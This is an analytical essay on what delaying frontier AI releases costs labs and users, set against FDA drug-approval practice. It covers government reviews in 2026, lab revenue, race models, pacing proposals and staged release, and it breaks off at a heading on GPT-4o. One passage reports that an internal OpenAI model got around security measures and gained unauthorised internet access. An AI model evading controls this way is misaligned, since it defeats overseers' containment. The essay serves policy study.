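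The delays in June did not come from this procedure, which officials had not yet fully worked out. Anthropic unveiled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and took both offline days later to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, was still offline after two weeks. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, and said it expected to widen access "in the coming weeks".

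The government kept one model from everyone for at least two weeks, kept another from nearly everyone, and limited access to a third for weeks, by OpenAI's account. These are the clearest cases of government-caused delay in the public record, but they are poor evidence of how much delay a proper review would cause, because there was no published test for the models to pass. Drug companies, by contrast, know what evidence the FDA requires, even if its critics think it requires too much. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said that almost nobody in the field saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable offline. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants more regulation of AI, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest model.

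Officials completed the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News reported that they had not published it by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not check how long its tests were supposed to take, or whether any review of GPT-6 Astra had followed the framework. OpenAI attributes that model's delay to its own work on safeguards and does not mention waiting for the government.

In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then declined twice in a month to submit a model to AISI.

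This request probably reduced testing more than it delayed any release. A lab that has to let American officials go first can either wait for the British testers or release the model without them. If each review takes three weeks, doing them one after the other takes six weeks instead of three, and a lab in a hurry will be tempted to drop the second. The public then gets the model just as early, but fewer people have checked it for problems.

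The administration withdrew the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story citing the Telegraph, reported the reversal on 12 October, two weeks before SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra. The withdrawal explains how AISI could contribute to the model's system card in November. There is no public sign that any American or British government review delayed the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra.

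## Competitive position: what a lab loses by releasing later than a rival

A lab that holds back a finished model while a rival releases one can lose ground to that rival in revenue, users, staff and capability. The public may lose very little, because people who wanted a better model can use the rival's. When a lab says it cannot wait, it usually means its own loss, which is a poor guide to what the public loses.

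### A four-week hold

In the forgone-benefit formula, the best alternative to a new AI model is often a rival's product. The closer a substitute that product is, the less users lose while the lab delays release, but the lab loses more because its customers can switch more easily.

Anthropic is a convenient example because it published its figures before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. The company gets most of this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, so four weeks of revenue come to roughly

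*$81 billion ÷ 13 = $6.2 billion*

Its reported revenue for July to September, $16.956 billion, implies only $5.2 billion for four weeks, because sales were still growing quickly.

Customers would go on paying for Anthropic's older models during a four-week hold, so the company would lose less than the full $6.2 billion. Suppose the new model would have raised sales by 10%, and each extra dollar users spent would have given them $2 of value beyond the price. In the weak-substitution case, no rival has a similar model and no customers leave. In the strong-substitution case, a rival has just released a model that offers 90% of the same improvement. Customers who account for 10% of Anthropic's sales switch to it during the hold, and half of them stay away for another 24 weeks.

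| | Weak substitution | Strong substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales the new model would have brought | $0.62 billion | $0.62 billion |
| Existing sales lost during the hold | 0 | $0.62 billion |
| Sales lost in the next 24 weeks | 0 | $1.86 billion |
| Anthropic's total loss | $0.62 billion | $3.10 billion |
| Users' loss | $1.24 billion | $0.12 billion |

With strong substitution, Anthropic loses five times as much and users lose a tenth as much. Most of Anthropic's extra loss goes to the rival. The percentages are invented. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a lab with fewer customers spends less on running its models, unless it has already committed to paying for the chips.

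It is hard to say which column is closer to the truth. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, helped by competitive new models and large price cuts, while Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' in practice. That suggests customers respond to quality within months. But Anthropic's slower growth was still about 47% in a single quarter, so customers were hardly abandoning it.

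But a new leading model evidently doesn't guarantee more sales, at least within a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, yet its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's rose by about 14% in October alone.

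In June, US government restrictions took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. This was worse than a hold, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in the following quarter. However, the government restricted OpenAI's new model at about the same time, so Anthropic's main rival could not take full advantage.

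*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held back Mythos for four months for safety. Anthropic's sales grew enormously during 2026 anyway. They might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that a few weeks' delay would ruin a leading lab.

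### What users lose when a model is missing

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. The block let researchers compare Italians with other Europeans who still had access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Output among the Italian programmers fell by around half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. The short dip may reflect the time people spent looking for a way back to ChatGPT or for a substitute.

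The same economists got a different result from a larger sample of more than 36,000 users. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither version found a large and lasting loss.

Investors seemed much more worried. Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies with high exposure to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in companies with low exposure. One bad month can't explain a gap that large. If a company worth 15 years of profits lost half its profit for a month, its value should fall by only about 0.3%. Investors presumably feared a longer ban or stricter rules, or something unrelated happened to those companies.

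Users would probably lose more today than the Italian evidence suggests. ChatGPT was much less useful in 2023, when few companies had built their work around it, and AI agents now do tasks that would take a skilled person a day. On the other hand, Italians lost a product they already had, whereas when a lab delays a new model, its users can keep using the old one.

Europeans have often waited for new AI products because of privacy rules. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but did not launch it in the European Union until July, after Ireland's regulator asked for more information. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU ten months later. People in most of the EU could use ChatGPT throughout those ten months, so they missed only whatever advantages Claude had over a fairly similar chatbot.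 Anthropic missed ten months of signing up customers there, some of whom must have got used to ChatGPT. There are no good estimates of either loss, but Anthropic's was very likely larger per person affected.

### The price of four months in drugs

Drug companies compete too, but patents reduce what they lose by being slow. A rival cannot simply copy a patented drug while its inventor finishes the trials. Under a 1984 American law, a company can also recover up to five years of the patent time it uses up in testing and review. For five years after the FDA approves a new active ingredient, it generally cannot accept an application for a generic copy. A frontier lab has no such protection. While it spends two months testing a model that can do a valuable new task, another lab can release one that does the same task.

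A patent does not, however, protect a company from a rival's different drug for the same disease, and companies facing such rivals pay for speed. Since 2007 the FDA has given priority review vouchers to companies that develop drugs for certain neglected diseases, and later for rare diseases in children. (These are separate from the national priority vouchers that Makary introduced in 2025.) A voucher shortens the FDA's target for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. Companies may sell their vouchers, so the resale price is the market price for saving about four months of review.

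The first voucher sold for $67.5 million in 2014. The price reached $350 million in 2015, settled at around $100 million for several years as more vouchers became available, and had risen to about $150 million by 2025. At $100 million for about four months, each month's head start costs about $25 million. That price reflects what a company gains from selling earlier and getting ahead of rivals, and has little to do with how much patients gain. A company that buys a voucher for a very profitable drug may also value the time at much more than it pays.

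Even in the weak case, Anthropic's loss from a four-week hold was $620 million, about 25 times what a drug company pays, through a voucher, to shorten review by a month. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the $620 million is revenue and the voucher figure is closer to profit. But a voucher speeds up one of the many drugs a large company sells, while a frontier lab earns most of its money from a few models, which helps explain why the labs feel more pressure.

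A head start may also be worth less than a company pays for it. Sanofi and Regeneron bought the first voucher sold to speed up the review of their cholesterol drug Praluent, because Amgen was about to apply for approval of a very similar drug, Repatha. The FDA approved Praluent in July 2015, about five weeks before Repatha. Yet by 2018 Repatha was earning $550 million a year and Praluent about $300 million, so in this one case the lead brought little lasting advantage.

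Being first can even slow a company down. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company with a new kind of high-risk medical device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than the companies that followed. Stern estimated that this delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. New technology did not explain most of the difference. Reviews became shorter once the FDA published clear guidelines on what it wanted to see, so the agency's uncertainty seems to have delayed the pioneers.

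AI pioneers may face a similar disadvantage even without a regulator. OpenAI had to write a new hacking test for GPT-6 Astra, and a lab whose model reaches that level later can learn from OpenAI's methods. If it does, it needs less time for testing, which narrows a careful leader's head start over a careful follower.

### The argument from influence

The labs' best reason for worrying about their competitive position is safety rather than money. Delaying one release to make it safer could make AI as a whole more dangerous. Suppose a careful lab waits, loses its customers and its best researchers, and falls a year behind. The most capable models would then come from less careful labs. The careful lab would have few chances to study dangerous models, and governments and competitors would have less reason to listen to it.

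Amodei gives a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts a safety practice and competition pushes other labs to copy it. For example, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A leading lab has more influence on the others, but Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works to some extent for a lab in second place.

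Those concessions matter because, if a lab in second place keeps most of its influence, it loses little by holding a release for a few weeks, and the argument supports taking the time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the best current practice is woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the gain in safety doesn't justify encouraging the race to superintelligence.

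Another problem with the argument is that it can justify almost any shortcut. Each week of testing loses the lab a little influence, and the lab can always say that it will use its influence for something more important later. The people making this judgement also stand to gain a lot of money if they decide to release. They may still be right, since a lab that had fallen far behind would matter less. But the argument is much more convincing for a year's delay than for a month's, and most of the holds that labs have considered are closer to a month.

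### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

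If anyone can already get instructions for a certain attack from a rival's model, OpenAI protects almost nobody by refusing to give them. This reasoning is weaker for other dangers. A second model that breaks into computers on its own initiative adds to the damage done by the first, and so does a second product that people can misuse by accident.

The clause could also lower standards step by step. Suppose one lab relaxes its safeguards to slightly above a reckless competitor's, and a third lab with a similar clause then relaxes its own because of the first. Each could truthfully claim that its decision added little to the risk. OpenAI's conditions should slow this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

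Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy includes more recommendations for the whole industry and commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports. According to TIME, the company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

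Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the magazine that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The original promise had been useful because it would have bound Anthropic when competition made it hard to keep. But a promise the company was never going to keep gave the public false comfort, and the public may be better off knowing that.

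### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by the philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman, models how competition can erode safety. Several teams are trying to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the winner chose, and if it isn't safe, the result is a disaster for everybody.

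The teams also differ in "enmity", which measures how much they would hate to see a rival win. At 0 they don't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at 1 they regard a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team ends up choosing

*safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity*

up to a maximum of 1. If it chose any more safety than this, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

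So a leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead, which is roughly how Anthropic's new policy treats a delay. Surprisingly, the danger in the model also grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is can work out exactly how much safety to give up.

The model describes a single race with one prize, unlike an ordinary product launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other several times, and each kept most of its customers while behind. The model also leaves out that safety can help a lab win business. The model fits better if the labs are right that AI will soon automate AI research, because a small lead might then quickly become decisive.

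### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as meaning that the company would not slow down alone. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had done so to a limited extent, by postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted the time to keep improving its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

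Amodei called six weeks "substantial", given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of work would be equivalent to losing about three months in 2025.

But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its calculation is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. When the training run starts, it can use whatever the researchers have discovered since November, which makes up for most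 of the lost progress.

If that is right, Anthropic lost much less from the delay than it first appears, and the public lost very little in postponed benefits. The delay also did little to slow AI down, though that was not its main purpose. Six weeks spent making the model harder to steal could be very useful even if the model arrives on almost the same date, and the estimate is not meant to measure that benefit.

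As its other measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic describes this as an experiment. Lifland's group estimates that keeping it up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short wait that applies to every model can therefore delay automation more than a single pause three times as long.

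Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies have acknowledged that such delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of its announcement, which suggests that investors were not worried about it losing its lead, though one day's trading is weak evidence because shares move for many reasons.

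### Rules that would slow every lab

Many people at the labs would prefer everyone to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. These tools would make a slowdown possible if one became necessary, but the statement did not ask for a pause.

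Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on a Saturday in September, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. This split is what one would expect if the labs mainly fear falling behind one another. A common slowdown leaves their relative positions about the same, but Nvidia sells chips to all of them and could lose sales from each.

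In November Amodei proposed a law that would make every American lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. The rule concerns the lab's own research, so it would not by itself stop customers from using the new model. Unlike a drug review, which makes patients wait for the drug itself, the public's only loss under this rule would be that later models arrive more slowly.

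The wait would delay progress by more than its own length, because each model helps to build the next and the delays add up. Lifland's group estimates a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months for nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. The effects are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates suggest that the proposal would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing could gain. They all come from one model of how AI speeds up research, which could easily be wrong.

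OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different common limit, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until people could better understand and monitor AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other ways of setting a pace. Labs could manipulate the score, and Pachocki acknowledges that it is hard to compare between labs and doesn't measure progress made after pretraining.

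### Competition law and foreign labs

A rule that applies to every lab changes who bears the loss. If only Anthropic holds back a model, its customers can switch to OpenAI. If every lab must hold back new models for four weeks, no lab loses customers to another, but users go without the whole improvement for that time. This is the weak-substitution column in the earlier example, where users lose ten times as much as when a single lab waits and a good substitute exists. The FDA's rules also apply to every company, so critics of drug lag have a much stronger complaint on behalf of patients than on behalf of drug companies.

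This is also why agreements between companies to delay their products are suspect under competition law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the labs could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Several executives publicly endorsing the same idea is very different from a secret deal to fix output. Even so, the subscribers are right that customers can lose when competitors agree to slow down, and the labs would be in a much stronger legal position if Congress set the pace.

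Congress cannot impose a delay on Chinese labs. Amodei estimates that American labs are six to twelve months ahead, so a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of their lead if Chinese labs did not slow down at all. Chinese labs probably would slow down somewhat, since they learn from American models. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and wants tighter chip controls to protect it. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than any lead American labs could have. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and then try hard to negotiate an international deal.

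Drug regulators rarely have this difficulty, because a foreign company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a drug to Americans, however it is regulated at home. The United States could set conditions for selling foreign AI models too, but it would have much more trouble stopping people from downloading a model whose weights are public. It also cannot directly make a foreign lab wait before using its own model for research.

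### Whether common rules favour the largest labs

Critics of regulation often suspect that large companies welcome rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Research on drug regulation offers some support for this. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examined 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including many that the agency had not approved, and found that larger companies got faster approvals. The paper also cites earlier research which found that the 1962 amendments hurt productivity most at smaller companies.

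Up to 70% of the larger companies' advantage came from two causes. FDA staff knew these companies better because they had handled more of their applications, which alone explained 30 to 55% of the advantage. The agency was also quicker with the first drugs for a disease, when patients were pressing hardest for a treatment. Stern found the opposite for devices, where the first company waited longest. The researchers also collected data on lobbying but found no consistent support for the usual explanation, political influence.

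Familiarity could give large AI labs the same advantage even if no one behaves corruptly. The White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing new models only to selected companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the government to publish it. Stern's results suggest that publishing the framework would help newcomers, because clear guidelines shortened reviews for companies that had no earlier example to follow.

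How much a rule favours the largest labs depends on what it requires. A lab with $81 billion in annual revenue can easily pay for a $20 million set of tests, while a start-up with $50 million would have to spend 40% of its revenue on them. A waiting period, by contrast, hurts the leading lab most, because that lab has the best model to put to work and its rivals gain time to catch up. Amodei's proposed wait would apply only to frontier models with much greater capabilities, so most small developers would never have to wait.

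## Staged and conditional release

A developer can release a product in stages instead of giving it to everyone or no one. It first gives the product to a limited group, or releases it on conditions, and widens access as evidence comes in. This differs from just releasing the product sooner because the developer or a regulator limits who may use the product or how, someone keeps collecting evidence, and someone can withdraw the product if the evidence is bad. The FDA's national priority vouchers mostly led to release that was faster but not staged, since a voucher shortened the review without adding any such conditions.

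A staged release becomes an ordinary fast release if people neglect the later steps. When a company never finishes its follow-up trial, patients keep taking a drug backed by weak evidence, just as they would if the FDA had lowered its standard.

### Three routes to a drug before full approval

| Route | Who can get the drug | What the FDA wants to see first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
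| Expanded access | Patients with a serious disease who have no good alternative and cannot join a trial | Possible benefit that justifies the risk | The ordinary trials continue |
| Accelerated approval | Anyone whose doctor prescribes it | An effect on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | The company runs a trial to confirm the benefit |
| Emergency authorisation | People the FDA specifies, during a declared emergency | Evidence that the drug may work, and likely benefits greater than the risks | The FDA revises or revokes the authorisation as it learns more |

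Expanded access has the tightest limits. A doctor usually requests the drug for one patient, and the FDA grants about 99% of requests. The company can still refuse, perhaps because it has little of the drug to spare or fears that a death will damage the drug's reputation. Expanded access also produces little evidence, because the patients are very ill and nobody compares them with similar patients who did not get the drug.

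Accelerated approval mainly requires the company to show later that the drug really helps. It does not limit the number of patients.

Emergency authorisation is the easiest form of conditional release to reverse. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID patients on 28 March 2020 and revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after Britain's RECOVERY trial had found no benefit. The mistake lasted only eleven weeks because hospital patients with COVID usually recover or die within a month, so a trial could produce results quickly.

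### What the AIDS protests changed

The protesters who came to the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 pushed the agency towards expanded access and accelerated approval, though they invented neither. The FDA had been letting some patients have unapproved drugs for years, and had written a rule about it in 1987. Congress created emergency authorisation separately, after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

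Most AIDS patients could not get into a trial, so activists asked for a "parallel track" that would let patients take a drug while it was still being tested. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known AIDS scientist, endorsed the idea in 1989. That autumn Bristol-Myers began giving its new drug ddI to patients outside its trials, and more than 20,000 people received it this way before the FDA approved it in October 1991. Researchers worried that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug outside it. The trials filled slowly at first, but they finished.

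Accelerated approval addressed a different delay, the years a trial takes to show whether a drug reduces deaths. The FDA approved the HIV drug ddI largely because it raised patients' CD4 counts, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys. The agency adopted a formal rule in December 1992 allowing approval on this kind of evidence.

The following year, a trial of more than 1,700 people in Britain, Ireland and France showed that an indirect measure can mislead. People who took the AIDS drug AZT before they had symptoms kept higher CD4 counts than people who waited, but they did not live longer. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to give accelerated approval to another drug, saquinavir, without a much larger trial. The FDA approved it in December 1995 anyway. Saquinavir was the first of the protease inhibitors, and combinations that included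 these drugs helped cut American AIDS deaths by almost half in 1997. The activists had good reason to distrust CD4 counts, but waiting for better evidence would still have done great harm in this case.

### How accelerated approval has performed

Most of the recent evidence concerns cancer drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for at least five years. The FDA converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% left the market, and 15% were still waiting for trial results after a median of 6.3 years, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Only 43% of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better.

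That is 29 conversions and 20 drugs with a proven benefit, so the FDA gave regular approval to at least nine drugs without such proof. It often accepts evidence that a tumour took longer to grow, which may not matter to the patient. The 43% could also be slightly too high. According to OncLive, a cancer news site, the researchers had to rely on other published data for seven drugs with unfinished trials, and those data may overstate the benefit. But some of those seven may turn out to work.

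Whether 43% is a bad result depends on what happens to patients who take the other drugs. Suppose equally many patients take each drug for equally long, a good drug does each of them a benefit *B*, and the rest do a harm *H*. Early access is worthwhile on average if

*0.43 × B > 0.57 × H*

so the harm has to be less than about three-quarters of the benefit. A patient with no other treatment loses time and money on a useless drug and suffers its side effects. A patient who gave up a proven treatment to take it also loses whatever that treatment would have done. Accelerated approval is therefore much easier to defend for diseases that doctors cannot otherwise treat. The calculation also treats every unproven drug as useless, which is probably too harsh.

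The longer a bad drug stays on sale, the more harm it does. AACR reports that the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Part of the fall is an artifact of the study's timing, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to leave the market by the time the study came out in 2024. The same effect would make recent conversions look faster, so it can't explain why they became slower.

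Companies have little reason to hurry confirmatory trials, because they are already selling the drug and a bad result could end the sales. Liu told RAPS (2024) that these trials often end long after the accelerated approval and still leave "a significant amount of residual uncertainty" about whether a drug works, and for what.

A count over a longer period gives a similar withdrawal rate. *Exposure to US cancer drugs with lack of confirmed benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and Wang, 2023) found that 15 of 65 (23%) cancer treatments with accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2022 had been withdrawn because nobody could show a benefit. The two counts include many of the same drugs, so their agreement only modestly supports the rate.

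Congress has since given the FDA more authority and a quicker procedure for withdrawing these drugs when companies don't keep their commitments, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported. The agency can also require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval. Drugs approved from 2013 to 2017 predate these changes, so their record provides little evidence of whether the changes work.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the best-known failure. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. With more data, Biogen found that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial and had done nothing in the other. About a third of patients on the high dose developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the positive trial was not enough to show the drug worked, and the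 eleventh was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval anyway, because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three advisers resigned, including Kesselheim, who later worked on the cancer study.

Biogen had until 2030 to confirm the drug's benefit. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for it outside trials, so few patients took it. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody may ever learn whether it worked.

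Yet the FDA used the same indirect measure for a similar drug, lecanemab, with a much better outcome. It granted lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval six months later, because a trial of about 1,800 patients had shown 27% slower decline. That trial had finished before the accelerated approval. The comparison supports the rule that companies should start the confirmatory trial before they start selling the drug.

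### Tests before sale, withdrawal after it, or lawsuits

Governments can also control risky products by ordering them off the market or by letting the people they harm sue. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) presents a mathematical model of when each method is best.

In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Everyone shares an estimate of the chance that it is good, and this estimate moves up or down as evidence arrives, first from tests and then from use. The best policy has three cut-offs:

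*abandon testing ≤ withdraw from sale ≤ release*

Suppose these thresholds are 20%, 40% and 80%. A product with a 50% chance of being good should stay in testing if it has not been released, but stay on sale if it has. The decisions differ because before release the company can still learn more in a safer way, whereas after release the only alternative is to withdraw the product for good.

In the model, a company left alone would release a product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one. The right correction depends mainly on how much of a good product's benefit the company fails to capture. If the company captures all of it, the government can make the company pay for all the harm of a bad product, and the company will then make the right decisions by itself.

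If a company captures only part of its product's value to society, full liability makes it too cautious. Suppose a good product is worth 100 a year to society but only 40 to the company, and a bad one does society a net harm of 200 a year while still earning the company 40. Full liability would charge the company 240 a year for a bad product, so it would bear the whole loss of 200 but get only 40% of the gain from a good one. A charge of 120 would leave it with a loss of 80, which is 40% of society's loss and matches its share of the gain. The company would then withdraw a bad product at the right time, but it would still test too little, because it would pay the full cost of the tests and get only 40% of their value.

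Henry and colleagues conclude that when a product has large benefits that its developer doesn't capture, the government should drop liability and rely on approval and withdrawal. It should also set the standards for both a little below the ideal, to encourage companies to keep developing useful products. When the uncaptured benefits are smaller, the standards can be ideal, and some liability discourages companies from persisting with doubtful products.

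This roughly matches practice. Lawsuits are the main check on ordinary consumer goods, while drugs go through long trials and aircraft fall somewhere in between. The American aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, whereas drugs take twelve years on average from animal testing to approval. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people, so matching current practice does not prove that an approach is right.

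Frontier AI is probably more like drugs than toasters, because users get much of the benefit and a lab could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Both facts weaken the case for relying on lawsuits.

### When it is safe to learn from use

The model makes learning after release look attractive partly because it assumes that evidence about the product keeps arriving while the product is on sale, and that withdrawal ends the harm at once. For these assumptions to hold in practice, harm must appear quickly, and someone must be able to trace it to the product and stop it.

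Henry and colleagues note that when the harm comes all at once, the threat of liability no longer gives the company a reason to withdraw, because the damage is already done. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision on an activity that is costly to undo, such as a merger. If nobody is going to undo a release, the decision to release has to be right.

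Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine met the three conditions well. American officials paused its use in April 2021, less than seven weeks after authorisation, because six women had developed blood clots among nearly seven million people vaccinated. The clots appeared within about two weeks of vaccination, alongside an unusual blood disorder that made doctors suspect the vaccine. Vioxx met the conditions poorly, because heart attacks are common and nothing about an individual case suggested that the drug had caused it.

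The size of the first stage matters too. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week. Investigators notice a pattern after ten cases, then need four weeks to find the cause and stop the harm.

| | Released to 1,000,000 people | Released first to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per week | 100 | 1 |
| Time until the tenth case | Less than a day | 10 weeks |
| Total cases before the harm stops | About 410 | 14 |

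The small first stage prevents about 400 injuries, but if the product had been safe, 990,000 people would have waited 14 weeks with no safety benefit. If investigators could trace and stop the harm in one day, the full release would injure only about 24 people and the small one about ten. A quick way to withdraw a product can therefore prevent many of the same injuries as a small first stage, as long as people notice the harm.

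### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

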